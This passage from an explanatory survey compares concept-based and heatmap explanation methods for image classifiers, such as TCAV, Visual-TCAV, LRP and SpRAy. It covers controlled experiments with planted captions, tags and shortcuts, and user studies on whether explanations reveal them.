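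ConEx then combines the maps for all the concepts, weighting each one by the relative fall in the class probability after blanking out the concept's region. This weight measures the effect of the region rather than the concept, so a golf ball's dimples and round shape, which cover nearly the same region, would get nearly the same weight. The weighting can also turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. If blanking out a concept's region raises the probability, the weight is negative, and multiplying it by negative relevance gives a positive number.

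Elisha and colleagues tested the combined maps by revealing pixels from most to least important, called insertion, and by removing them in the same order, called deletion. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. They also tried the concept maps with other attribution methods in place of LRP. IIA is related to Integrated Gradients. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

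| Attribution method | Insertion, alone | Insertion, in ConEx | Deletion, alone | Deletion, in ConEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 47.54 | 56.99 | 15.49 | 9.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 54.92 | 58.68 | 12.68 | 8.92 |
| IIA | 58.39 | 58.96 | 9.48 | 8.65 |

The LRP version scored 59.21 on insertion and 8.34 on deletion. ConEx helped SHAP a great deal and IIA only a little, and the combined results are close together. The concept maps therefore seem to account for much of the combined methods' performance, probably by concentrating the heatmap on the object. Making CAVs with Visual-TCAV's method instead gave 56.98 on insertion and 10.61 on deletion, which supports using segments.

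These tests score the combined heatmap, so they do not show whether ConEx divided the credit correctly among the concepts. If a classifier recognises horses by a watermark, a faithful explanation has to include the watermark, but Elisha and colleagues count the exclusion of spurious correlations as an advantage. A language model asked to describe a horse is unlikely to suggest a watermark, and one in the background would not help to cover the horse.

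ConEx removes the need to choose concepts by hand and shows where each one contributes. It still depends on LRP's rules, and it adds a new source of disagreement because the explanation also depends on how two other models represent the class's appearance. *CE-FAM* (2025) also gives each concept a region and a contribution.

### Why vision transformers are harder

The concept maps in Visual-TCAV and ConEx rely on the layout of a convolutional layer, in which activations at the top left mostly correspond to the top left of the image. In a vision transformer, attention mixes information between patches, so the activations for a patch of sky may contain evidence about a zebra elsewhere in the image. De Santis and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving transformers to later work.

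ConEx works only partly on transformers. Elisha and colleagues made CAVs for two transformers by averaging the activations of the patches that overlap a segment, then used the CAVs to score concepts for whole classes. They describe locating the concepts in an image as an open problem and produce pixel maps only for convolutional networks.

A backward pass avoids part of this difficulty because it follows the evidence through the attention layers to the pixels. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) applies this to DINOv3, a vision transformer, to study how networks recognise individual animals. It uses a version of LRP that treats part of the attention calculation as constant, which conserved relevance much better than the alternative rule. It also measures each pixel against the image's average colour, because a black reference would give black fur no relevance.

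The maps explain a linear classifier for a biological concept, so like concept activation regions, they show where the network detects the concept but not whether it uses the concept to identify the animal. The classifier classifies a photograph by its similarity to selected example images, and the method produces a separate heatmap of the photograph for each example. These heatmaps are often almost the same, apart from a sign that depends on whether the example has the concept. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* attributes this to the examples' activations, which are so alike that LRP starts from nearly the same relevance each time. Matching heatmaps from different examples are therefore not independent evidence of where the concept is.

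## Which explanation is right when the experimenter knows the answer?

Nobody knows whether the networks that recognised the bear and the golf ball used fur and grass, so those photographs cannot show which method was right. To avoid this problem, researchers in four experiments trained networks on pictures that contain two possible clues, such as an object and a caption. They then changed the pictures to find out which clue each network used, and checked the explanations against the result.

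### Captions under photographs

Kim and colleagues trained four networks on their captioned photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. For one network, the caption always matched the picture. For two others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption in some photographs, and for the fourth, it did so in all of them.

To find out whether a network relied on the object or the caption, the experimenters tested it on photographs without captions. It should do well on these only if it had learned to recognise the object. For TCAV, they made a CAV for each object from photographs of its class, and one for each caption from pictures in which they had shuffled every pixel outside the caption.

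On cabs, all four networks stayed accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the object was high. On cucumbers, networks trained with more random words were more accurate without captions, and the TCAV score for the object rose with accuracy.

The experimenters tested heatmaps on fifty workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks. Each worker studied one network, trained with either perfect or entirely random captions. In each of six tasks, the worker looked at four photographs with heatmaps from Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient map. The worker then rated how important the object and the caption were to the network, and their own confidence.

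The workers identified the more important clue 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the clues or rated the wrong one higher. Very confident ratings were about as common for wrong answers as for right ones. Whenever one of the two heatmap methods led workers to the right clue, the other did not.

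The comparison was unequal because the workers never saw a TCAV score. The researchers compared the scores with the networks' accuracy themselves. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) states that people who saw TCAV scores almost always chose correctly, but the original paper describes no such test.

The 52% therefore reflects how people read the heatmaps as well as how accurate the heatmaps were.

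Accuracy without captions is also an imperfect guide to which clue matters more. Suppose that a network gives a class 2 points if the object is present and 3 points if the caption names it:

| Picture | "Cab" score | "Zebra" score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cab, no caption | 2 | 0 | cab |
| Cab with the caption "cab" | 5 | 0 | cab |
| Cab with the caption "zebra" | 2 | 3 | zebra |

This network recognises every cab without a caption, so by this test it relies on the object. But a correct caption contributes 3 of the 5 points, and a wrong one overrides the object. The test would therefore mark someone wrong for rating the caption as more important, even though a correct caption does contribute more than the object.

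Something like this may have happened with the network trained on perfect captions, where the workers rated the caption as more important for cabs. This explanation is less likely for the network trained on random captions, because using those captions would not have helped it classify the images. There too, the workers saw no clear difference between the clues, so either the heatmaps were misleading or people could not read them.

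### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) replaced the human judges with numerical measures. They cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random positions into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of 10 objects appears 1,000 times in each of 10 scenes, which gives 100,000 pictures.

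They trained one ResNet-50 to name the object and another to name the scene, and then tested both with one of the clues missing:

| Network | Both clues | Object only, on grey | Scene only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the object | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Names the scene | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Guessing would be right 10% of the time. Each network fails without its own clue but loses no accuracy without the other, so this experiment does not have the ambiguity of the captions.

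Yang and Kim compared TCAV with six heatmap methods: the plain gradient, gradient × input, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM. For each heatmap, they kept the positive attributions, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, and took their average over the object's pixels. They used these averages in three measures:

- The model contrast score is the object's average in the network that names objects, minus its average in the network that names scenes. For TCAV, it is the difference between the object's TCAV scores in the two networks. Higher is better.
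- The input dependence rate concerns only the network that names scenes. It is the percentage of pictures in which the pasted object gets less attribution than the piece of scene it covers. Random regions would give about 50%.
- The input independence rate uses a dog that makes no difference to the network. The researchers adjust a dog's pixels until adding it leaves all the class scores almost unchanged, although it still looks like a dog. The rate is the percentage of pictures in which adding this dog changes the region's attribution by less than 10%.

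The best method depended on the measure:

| Measure | Best methods | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Model contrast | TCAV, closely followed by Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad came third, and the plain gradient scored low |
| Input dependence | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient | does not apply to TCAV |
| Input independence | Grad-CAM and the plain gradient | most other methods failed on over 80% of the pictures; does not apply to TCAV |

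The plain gradient rarely assigned too much importance to a dog that did not affect the prediction, but its maps differed little between a network that relied on the object and one that did not. Integrated Gradients clearly highlighted the dog even when it did not affect the prediction. Yang and Kim suggest this happens because the method multiplies by the input, so a conspicuous change in the picture can alter the heatmap without altering the prediction.

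The experiment kept only positive attributions, which may make this failure look worse. Suppose some of the dog's pixels add 3 points to a class score and others subtract 3. The dog has no overall effect, and a complete set of attributions would sum to zero over its pixels. Without the negative attributions, the dog looks important. Someone who looked at such a heatmap would still be misled, but summing the signed attributions might give the right answer.

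The model contrast score also depends on each method's scale. If an object's average attribution is 0.6 in one network and 0.2 in the other, the contrast is 0.4. If a few very bright pixels compress the rest of the scale, the same averages might be 0.06 and 0.02, and the contrast would be only 0.04, even though the first network's average is still three times the second's. TCAV scores usually spread over much more of the range from 0 to 1, which gives TCAV an advantage.

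A further test avoids this problem by using correlations, which don't depend on scale. Yang and Kim trained ten networks to name scenes and varied how many of the ten scenes contained a dog. The dog became less useful for identifying bamboo forests as it appeared in more scenes, and useless once it appeared in all ten. They measured its importance by removing it from pictures of bamboo forests and recording the fall in accuracy. TCAV scores correlated most strongly with this fall, and Grad-CAM's only slightly less. The other methods' results changed much less from network to network, and guided backpropagation traced the dog's outline in all of them.

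The ten networks fall into roughly two groups. When one to six scenes contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 percentage points, with no steady trend. When seven or more scenes contained them, accuracy changed by at most 2 points. The correlation therefore mainly measures whether a method separates networks that rely on the dog from networks that don't.

TCAV's good result also came under favourable conditions. The example pictures for "dog" came from the same collection as the test pictures, and the researchers averaged TCAV's scores over all the layers that passed a significance test.

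### A colour that made no difference

Schrouff and colleagues kept the concepts the same and compared two ways of measuring their importance, TCAV and their own contribution-based method, ICS. They did not score pixel heatmaps.

The experiment used computer-generated, noisy pictures of bars that were red or green and vertical or horizontal, with no link between colour and orientation. A three-layer network learned to name the orientation and classified every test picture correctly. Changing only the colour of each bar changed the network's output probability by 0.0011 on average, which confirmed that colour had almost no effect.

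Even so, a linear classifier could detect the colour perfectly from each layer's activations. TCAV gave colour a significant score in two of the three layers. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, but the TCAV score discards their size. ICS was close to zero for colour. For orientation, it was about 0.5 on vertical bars and −0.5 on horizontal ones.

The researchers also trained a network to name the colour, so they could calculate the model contrast score. This is a concept's score in the network that needs it minus its score in the network that does not. For TCAV, the contrast should ideally be 0.5, because a concept that raises the class score in every picture gets 1 and an irrelevant one should get 0.5. ICS has no fixed target, but its contrast should be clearly positive. The table shows medians, with 95% intervals in brackets. The baseline for ICS is a black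 image.

| Concept and layer | TCAV | ICS |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, first | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Orientation, second | 0.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.39) |
| Orientation, third | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.42 (0.37 to 0.48) |
| Colour, first | 0.93 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.41 (0.33 to 0.47) |
| Colour, second | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) | 0.45 (0.38 to 0.50) |
| Colour, third | 1.00 (0.00 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.46 to 0.64) |

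TCAV's intervals are wide because its score for an irrelevant concept tends to be close to 0 or 1 and can jump from one to the other when researchers resample the images used to make the CAV.

The orientation rows make TCAV look worse than it would be in careful use. In the network that named colours, linear classifiers detected orientation with an AUC of only 51% to 59%, where guessing gives 50%. A user who checked this would discard the orientation CAVs. The same check would not rule out the colour CAVs in the network that named orientation, because they detect colour perfectly.

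Schrouff and colleagues repeated the comparison with pasted objects and scenes. These are the median contrasts for a ResNet-50, with ICS measured against a baseline that removes a large amount of the concept:

| Concept | TCAV, earlier block | ICS, earlier block | TCAV, last layer | ICS, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Bird | 0.70 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
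| Dog | 0.37 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Bamboo forest | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Bedroom | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| Bowling alley | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.83 |

In the last layer, ICS clearly separates the network that needs a concept from the one that doesn't. In the earlier block, ICS is close to zero for all three objects, although one of the networks needs them for its task. TCAV's medians there are closer to their target, but its intervals are wide.

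The size of the ICS contrast also depends heavily on the baseline. With a black image as the baseline, the contrasts in the last layer fall to between 0.15 and 0.21, and those for objects in the earlier block round to zero. Schrouff and colleagues think the CAVs are part of the cause, because a layer with many activations needs many example pictures to determine a direction. When they reduced the number of pictures per activation from 30 to 0.1 in the bars test, the ICS contrast fell from 45% to 15%.

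TCAV's target of 0.5 makes less sense for these networks, which have ten classes. The formula subtracts the highest TCAV score that any class gets in the network that does not need the concept. In the last layer, each of these scores can only be 0 or 1 for a given CAV. If each were a fair coin toss, the highest of the ten would be 1 more than 99.9% of the time. A concept that scored 1 in the network that needs it would then get a contrast of 0, even though its scores in the other network were random.

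These details help explain why TCAV ranked first in Yang and Kim's experiment but did badly here on similar pictures. Yang and Kim averaged over layers, which smooths out jumps between 0 and 1, while Schrouff and colleagues examined one layer and one CAV at a time. A single TCAV score from the last layer is weak evidence, but averages over several layers can distinguish networks that need an object from those that don't.

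### Tags that contradict the picture

De Santis and colleagues also used zebras, taxis and cucumbers to test Visual-TCAV, the method that multiplies a concept map by contributions. They added a tag instead of a caption, using a letter in a coloured square of random size and position. Zebras got a purple "Z", taxis a magenta "T" and cucumbers a cyan "C". They trained five small convolutional networks on sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the photographs had tags.

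They then tested each network on 200 photographs per class with the wrong caption, such as cucumbers with a "T". If the network still recognises the cucumber, it relies more on the object, and if it answers "taxi", it relies more on the caption. The network that gave 2 points for the object and 3 for the caption would recognise every object without a caption but misclassify every picture with a wrong one.

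Accuracy fell as the share of tagged photographs in training rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, most of which the networks mistook for taxis. Visual-TCAV's attributions for the cucumber and the "T" closely followed this change. Its attribution for the zebra fell along with accuracy, while its attribution for the "C" rose.

For the network trained without tags, TCAV correctly gave high scores to the objects and neutral or negative scores to the tags. For the other networks, it gave high scores to both, even where accuracy on wrongly tagged pictures had collapsed. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to TCAV's use of only the signs of the directional derivatives.

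The choice of layer may have contributed to this result. De Santis and colleagues measured Visual-TCAV's attributions in the last convolutional layer, after which the networks average each channel over the image. If they also calculated the TCAV scores there, and only a weighted sum follows the averaging, a single CAV can only score 0 or 1. An earlier layer might have given more gradual scores, as in the caption experiment, where TCAV did follow the change in accuracy for cucumbers.

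#### Asking GPT-5 to read the explanations

De Santis and colleagues also tested whether the explanations led to the right conclusion, using the language model GPT-5 as the reader. They used 60 pictures of cucumbers and taxis and two of the networks, one trained with no tags and the other with tags on every photograph. GPT-5 received the picture and an explanation and had to name the clue that seemed more responsible for the prediction. It could also answer that it did not know, which counted as wrong.

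| Class | Visual-TCAV | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cucumber | 96.67% | 60.00% | 51.67% |
| Taxi | 100.00% | 83.33% | 80.00% |
| Both | 98.33% | 71.67% | 65.83% |

Out of 120 explanations per method, GPT-5 answered correctly for 118 from Visual-TCAV, 86 from Grad-CAM and 79 from Integrated Gradients. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 answered that it could not tell for 15% of the Grad-CAM heatmaps, which accounts for some of that method's errors. When it did choose a clue, it was right about 84% of the time.

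But GPT-5 had an easier task with Visual-TCAV. It received two explanations, one for the object and one for the tag, each with a map, example pictures of the concept and a number for its attribution, so it could choose the clue with the larger number. With Grad-CAM or Integrated Gradients, it received one heatmap and had to judge by eye whether the tag or the object was brighter overall. For a fairer test, the researchers could have given GPT-5 the sums of each heatmap's attributions inside the tag's square and over the object.

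Visual-TCAV nearly always ranked the two clues correctly for these networks. The test did not include networks that use both clues, so the result is weaker evidence about them. The heatmaps may also have been more accurate than their scores suggest. A network trained without tags can still respond to a bright square, so some highlighting of the tag may be correct even if the object matters more.

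#### The tag that no network needed

The networks made almost no use of the "Z" tag. The one trained with tags on every photograph classified any picture without a "T" or a "C" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z". Visual-TCAV correctly gave the "Z" an attribution close to zero. The Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients heatmaps were also correct in not highlighting it, although they did highlight the "T" for taxis and the "C" for cucumbers.

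None of these explanations shows the network's actual rule, which depends on what is missing. The heatmaps for "zebra" were bright across the whole image, which De Santis and colleagues interpret as a search for the other tags. Someone who didn't already know the rule could easily interpret it as a response to the background. A different baseline might make the rule clearer. If the baseline were the same photograph with a "T" added, Integrated Gradients would attribute the increase in the zebra score to the place where the tag had been removed.

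Because the researchers placed the tags themselves, they could also check whether the concept maps marked the right locations. They scored the overlap between map and tag from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). In the network trained with tags on every photograph, the average score over three layers was 0.43 for the "C", 0.45 for the "T" and 0 for the "Z". On photographs without the tag, the maps for "C" and "T" were almost blank. The maps therefore roughly located the two tags that the network had learned and showed nothing for the one it had not learned.

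### LRP, DeepLIFT and birds with removable parts

None of the four experiments includes LRP or DeepLIFT, but some of the results indirectly suggest how they would do. In a ReLU network, LRP's basic rule is the same as gradient × input, which Yang and Kim tested. The basic rule should therefore also tend to highlight a conspicuous dog that makes no difference to the prediction. In Ancona and colleagues' comparison, DeepLIFT gave results very similar to Integrated Gradients on image networks, so it may have the same weakness. Neither argument covers LRP's alpha-beta rules.

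*FunnyBirds* (2023) provides 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species for testing such methods directly. Each complete bird has a body and five other parts, and an experimenter can remove any of the five without leaving another part unattached. Removing a part never turns a bird into another valid species, because every species has all five. The fall in the class score therefore shows how much the network relied on the part, and the picture has none of the grey patches or jagged holes that make other removal tests hard to interpret.

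The collection also records which pixels belong to each part. A researcher could add up an LRP or DeepLIFT heatmap over those pixels, make a CAV from pictures with and without the part, and compare both results with how far the score falls when the part is removed. That fall would still depend on the other parts. If either the wings or the tail is enough to identify a species, removing only one of them changes the score little, even though the network uses both.

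The four experiments also leave out vision transformers. The same test would work for a transformer, with the right answer defined the same way, because removing a part and measuring the score requires only pictures and predictions.

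## Which helps people find out that a classifier uses a shortcut?

The researchers in these four experiments knew which clues to compare because they had put them into the pictures. Someone inspecting a finished classifier may not know that a second clue exists. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital tag in the pictures, and the paper tests whether an explanation would alert her.

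### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on three tasks: estimating a child's age group from an X-ray of the hand, grading arthritis in X-rays of the knee, and recognising 10 breeds of dog. To create a shortcut, they changed the training pictures of a single class in one of three ways:

- they added a tag with the letters "MGH";
- they added a pair of vertical stripes;
- they slightly blurred the background.

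The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not. In the hand X-ray data, the changed images were those of children before puberty, so a network could learn that a tag means "pre-puberty".

To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they took pictures without it that the network did not assign to the changed class $j$. They then added the shortcut $s$ and counted how often the answer switched to $j$:

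$$\text{spurious score} = P\big[f(x + s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's prediction for image $x$. If adding the tag changes the prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 out of 100 X-rays of older and younger children, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as using the shortcut if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if its score was below 0.1 for every class and all three shortcuts. The score depends only on the network's predictions, so it provides a standard for judging the explanations.

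### Known shortcuts, unknown shortcuts and false alarms

They tested four heatmap methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. To compare two heatmaps, they used a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. This gave them three measures:

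- *Known shortcut*: on pictures with the shortcut, how closely do the heatmaps of a network that uses it resemble an ideal heatmap that marks only the shortcut? Higher is better.
- *Unknown shortcut*: on pictures without the shortcut, how closely do the heatmaps of that network resemble those of a normal one? Lower is better, because an engineer would notice nothing odd if they looked the same.
- *False alarm*: on pictures with the shortcut, how closely do the heatmaps of a normal network resemble those of a network that uses it? Lower is better.

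These are the results for the tag:

| Pictures | Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | known | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | unknown | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Hands | false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Knees | known | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | unknown | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Knees | false alarm | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
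| Dogs | known | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | unknown | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Dogs | false alarm | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network used it, though less clearly on knees. But they also marked it when the network did not use it. For Integrated Gradients on dogs, the similarity to the ideal heatmap was 0.79 for networks that used the tag and 0.77 for normal ones. The difference was larger on hands (0.67 versus 0.46). Part of this similarity may come from the large areas that both heatmaps leave dark. Even so, a bright tag on a picture of a dog is very weak evidence that the network uses the tag.

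Guided backpropagation was the best method for known shortcuts and the worst on the other two measures. This fits its failure in the original test with random weights.

The results for unknown shortcuts are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about, but for three of the methods, the heatmaps of the two networks were only weakly similar by the researchers' own scale. An engineer with only one network has no second set of heatmaps to compare. Even with a second network, she couldn't conclude from a difference that a tag was the cause, because two normal networks might also produce heatmaps that differ this much.

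This measure uses only pictures without the shortcut. If the engineer looked through the training pictures of children before puberty, she would find tags in them, and the heatmaps would mark the tags. She would then have to rule out a false alarm.

All four methods failed to reveal the blur shortcut, even when the researchers knew about it. Similarity to the ideal heatmap was between 0.13 and 0.35 across the three tasks.

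Adebayo and colleagues tested TCAV on the hand X-rays and the dogs. A radiologist marked the parts of the hand that doctors examine to judge age, such as the wrist and certain joints, and the researchers used these as the medical concepts. When they also tested the shortcut as a concept, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps because it did not indicate that normal networks relied on a shortcut.

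When only the ordinary concepts were tested, TCAV scores did not differ significantly between normal networks and those that used a shortcut. This does not prove that the scores were the same, but it is expected, because TCAV scores only the concepts that a user thinks of testing.

ACE looks for concepts without a user's list, but it may still miss a shortcut. When Adebayo and colleagues applied its segmentation step to their pictures, it separated the tag from its surroundings in only 25% of them, and it did not work for the stripes or the blur. At that rate, a set of 50 photographs would give about 12 with a usable tag, probably too few for ACE to keep the tag as a concept.

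### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to assess networks that recognise dog breeds. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the network might use a shortcut and did not warn the other group. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, the training pictures that most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

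| Participants saw | No warning, normal network | No warning, shortcut | Warning, normal network | Warning, shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the people who were warned about shortcuts and shown TCAV scores rejected the network that used a shortcut, giving it a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning, and that when people were warned, TCAV was the only effective method for visible shortcuts.

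This conclusion counts a rating of 3, the middle of the scale, as a failure to reject the network. Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave the faulty network a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave it a 4. The paper reports these differences as significant. The explanations therefore seem to have made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. A lower rating also doesn't show that someone had found the shortcut.

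SmoothGrad measures sensitivity, unlike LRP, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. But in the tests without people, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients differed by at most 0.09 on all three measures for both the tag and the blur, so Integrated Gradients probably would not have helped the participants much more than SmoothGrad. The same may be true of DeepLIFT, which usually gives similar results to Integrated Gradients on image networks. The experiment is weaker evidence about LRP, because LRP's heatmaps depend on the chosen rules.

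### Looking for a black border

Achtibat and colleagues tested LRP, Integrated Gradients and their own method, Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), on people. They trained two versions of VGG-16, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around the picture. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw pictures with the border, along with an explanation, and answered whether the border had affected the prediction. The study compared five methods in all, with a separate group of 25 people for each.

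| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

With Integrated Gradients heatmaps, people did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Grad-CAM came second and Integrated Gradients last, with ordinary LRP heatmaps and SHAP between them. Unlike LRP, CRP splits the heatmap by channel and adds example pictures, but the study doesn't show which of these two changes helped more.

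A black border may also be an unusually hard case for Integrated Gradients, because with a black baseline it gives black pixels no credit.

With every method, people were better at noticing that the border mattered than at noticing that it did not. Even with CRP, they wrongly said it mattered more than a quarter of the time. Their confidence and clarity ratings were poor predictors of their accuracy. The group that saw Integrated Gradients was the most confident, at about 77%. That group and the LRP heatmap group gave the highest ratings for clarity, while the CRP group gave the lowest.

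The question named the border, so these participants had in effect been warned, like the people whom Adebayo and colleagues warned. In both studies, the explanation that worked best included concepts. This fits the earlier experiment in which 50 workers studied heatmaps of captioned photographs and did little better than chance. But none of these studies shows that people can discover a shortcut from concepts that nobody has pointed out.

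### Predicting what a classifier will do

Schrouff and colleagues used a different task to test Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), their method for measuring a concept's contribution. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an Inception network would label each of 40 pictures from the internet "zebra". The pictures included difficult ones, such as a cross between a zebra and a donkey.

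All participants received basic information about the network, including some training pictures and its accuracy. The group that saw no explanations made correct predictions 69% of the time. A second group saw the importance of six concepts for the whole class and was right 65% of the time. A third saw this and the ICS values for each picture, and was right 82% of the time.

The class-level explanation did not help and may have done slight harm. Schrouff and colleagues note that the task was about individual pictures, many of them unusual, so it may have been a poor test of explanations for a whole class. Members of the third group also agreed with each other more often about what the network would output.

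The pictures that the network gets wrong are the most relevant for finding shortcuts. On these, the third group was right 74% of the time and the other two groups 68%, but there were only 11 such pictures, so the difference could be due to chance. Some participants also wondered whether the six concepts covered everything that mattered. If all six values are near zero, the network may have found no evidence for "zebra", or it may have used something that was not on the list. The study did not include a planted shortcut or a group with heatmaps, so it does not show which kind of explanation is better for finding shortcuts.

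### Searching thousands of heatmaps

Someone who looks at a few heatmaps can find the shortcut only if one of the pictures happens to contain it. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, instead use a computer to compare the heatmaps of a whole dataset. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.

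A classifier based on Fisher vectors, an older method, recognised horses well in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Its LRP heatmaps were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. A neural network trained on the same photographs relied mainly on the horse and rider.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of the pictures, the older classifier became much less likely to predict "horse", but the neural network was hardly affected. Adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". This kind of test rules out the false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues found, because it checks the network's predictions as well as its heatmaps.

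To search a whole class, they developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It calculates an LRP heatmap for every picture, measures how similar each pair is, and links the similar ones in a network of connections. From these links it calculates a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

$$L = I - D^{-1/2} A D^{-1/2}$$

Here $A$ contains the similarities, $D$ contains each heatmap's total similarity to the others, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The user estimates the number of groups from the smallest eigenvalues of $L$. If the heatmaps form four completely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. In real data the groups overlap slightly, so the user looks for a few eigenvalues near zero followed by a clear jump.

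For horses, SpRAy found four groups. In one, the classifier used the horse and rider, and in another it used hurdles and other signs of riding. In the other two it used the source tag, one for portrait pictures and one for landscape. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differed between these formats. A tag that appeared in a different place in every picture might not form a group.

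SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. The neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the strips added at the edges to make the pictures square. In aeroplane photographs, these strips were mostly plain blue. Changing how the strips were filled strongly affected the network's answers.

This is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut nobody suspected. It is consistent with Adebayo and colleagues' results for unknown shortcuts, because their heatmaps came from pictures without the shortcut, while SpRAy uses heatmaps of all the pictures. But the people who found the source tag and the blue strips were experts using their own method, and someone still has to look at each group of heatmaps and notice if it is suspicious. SpRAy would probably also be poor at detecting the blurred backgrounds, because they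 hardly showed up in the heatmaps.

In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), Anders, Weber and colleagues extended SpRAy to datasets as large as ImageNet, where nobody could inspect the eigenvalues of every class. They ranked the classes by how tight and well separated their groups of heatmaps were, so that a person could inspect the most suspicious ones first. They also warned that accidental shortcuts are harder to detect than planted triggers that override the real object, because accidental shortcuts usually appear together with genuine signs of the class and have less influence on the answer.

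*Software for dataset-wide XAI* repeats the PASCAL VOC analysis with an interactive tool and suggests viewing several groupings, since different settings can reveal different patterns. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans. It groups both the scans and their LRP heatmaps, then averages the heatmaps in each group to show which regions they have in common.

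### Finding with LRP, correcting with a CAV

Anders and colleagues use the two kinds of explanation in sequence. The search cannot start with TCAV, because the user would already have to know the shortcut. Once SpRAy has found a group of pictures with a suspicious tag, those pictures can serve as the concept examples for a CAV. The CAV gives the tag a direction in the network's activations, which a heatmap does not.

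With this direction, they can correct the network in two ways. The first, called projective correction, needs no further training. It replaces the amount of the tag in every picture's activations $a$ with the amount in a typical picture without the tag, $z$:

$$a' = a - \big[(a - z)\cdot v\big]\,v$$

Here $v$ is the CAV, with length 1. Suppose $v = (0.8, 0.6)$ and a picture with the tag has activations $(5, 0)$, so the amount along the CAV is 4. If that amount is 1 in a typical picture without the tag, the correction subtracts $3v$ and leaves $(2.6, -1.8)$. The rest of the network then receives the same amount of "tag" for every picture.

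The second method, augmentative correction, adds the tag's direction to the activations of other classes and continues training. The tag then appears with many different labels, so it no longer helps predict any of them.

The projective method makes the strong assumption that everything else the network needs lies at right angles to the CAV. In Achtibat and colleagues' study of ImageNet, a channel that detected watermarks on pictures of safes also responded to similar watermarks in the classes "whistle", "mop", "screw" and "can opener". Finding these other classes is useful, but the same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers, so removing it everywhere could cause new mistakes. Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes.

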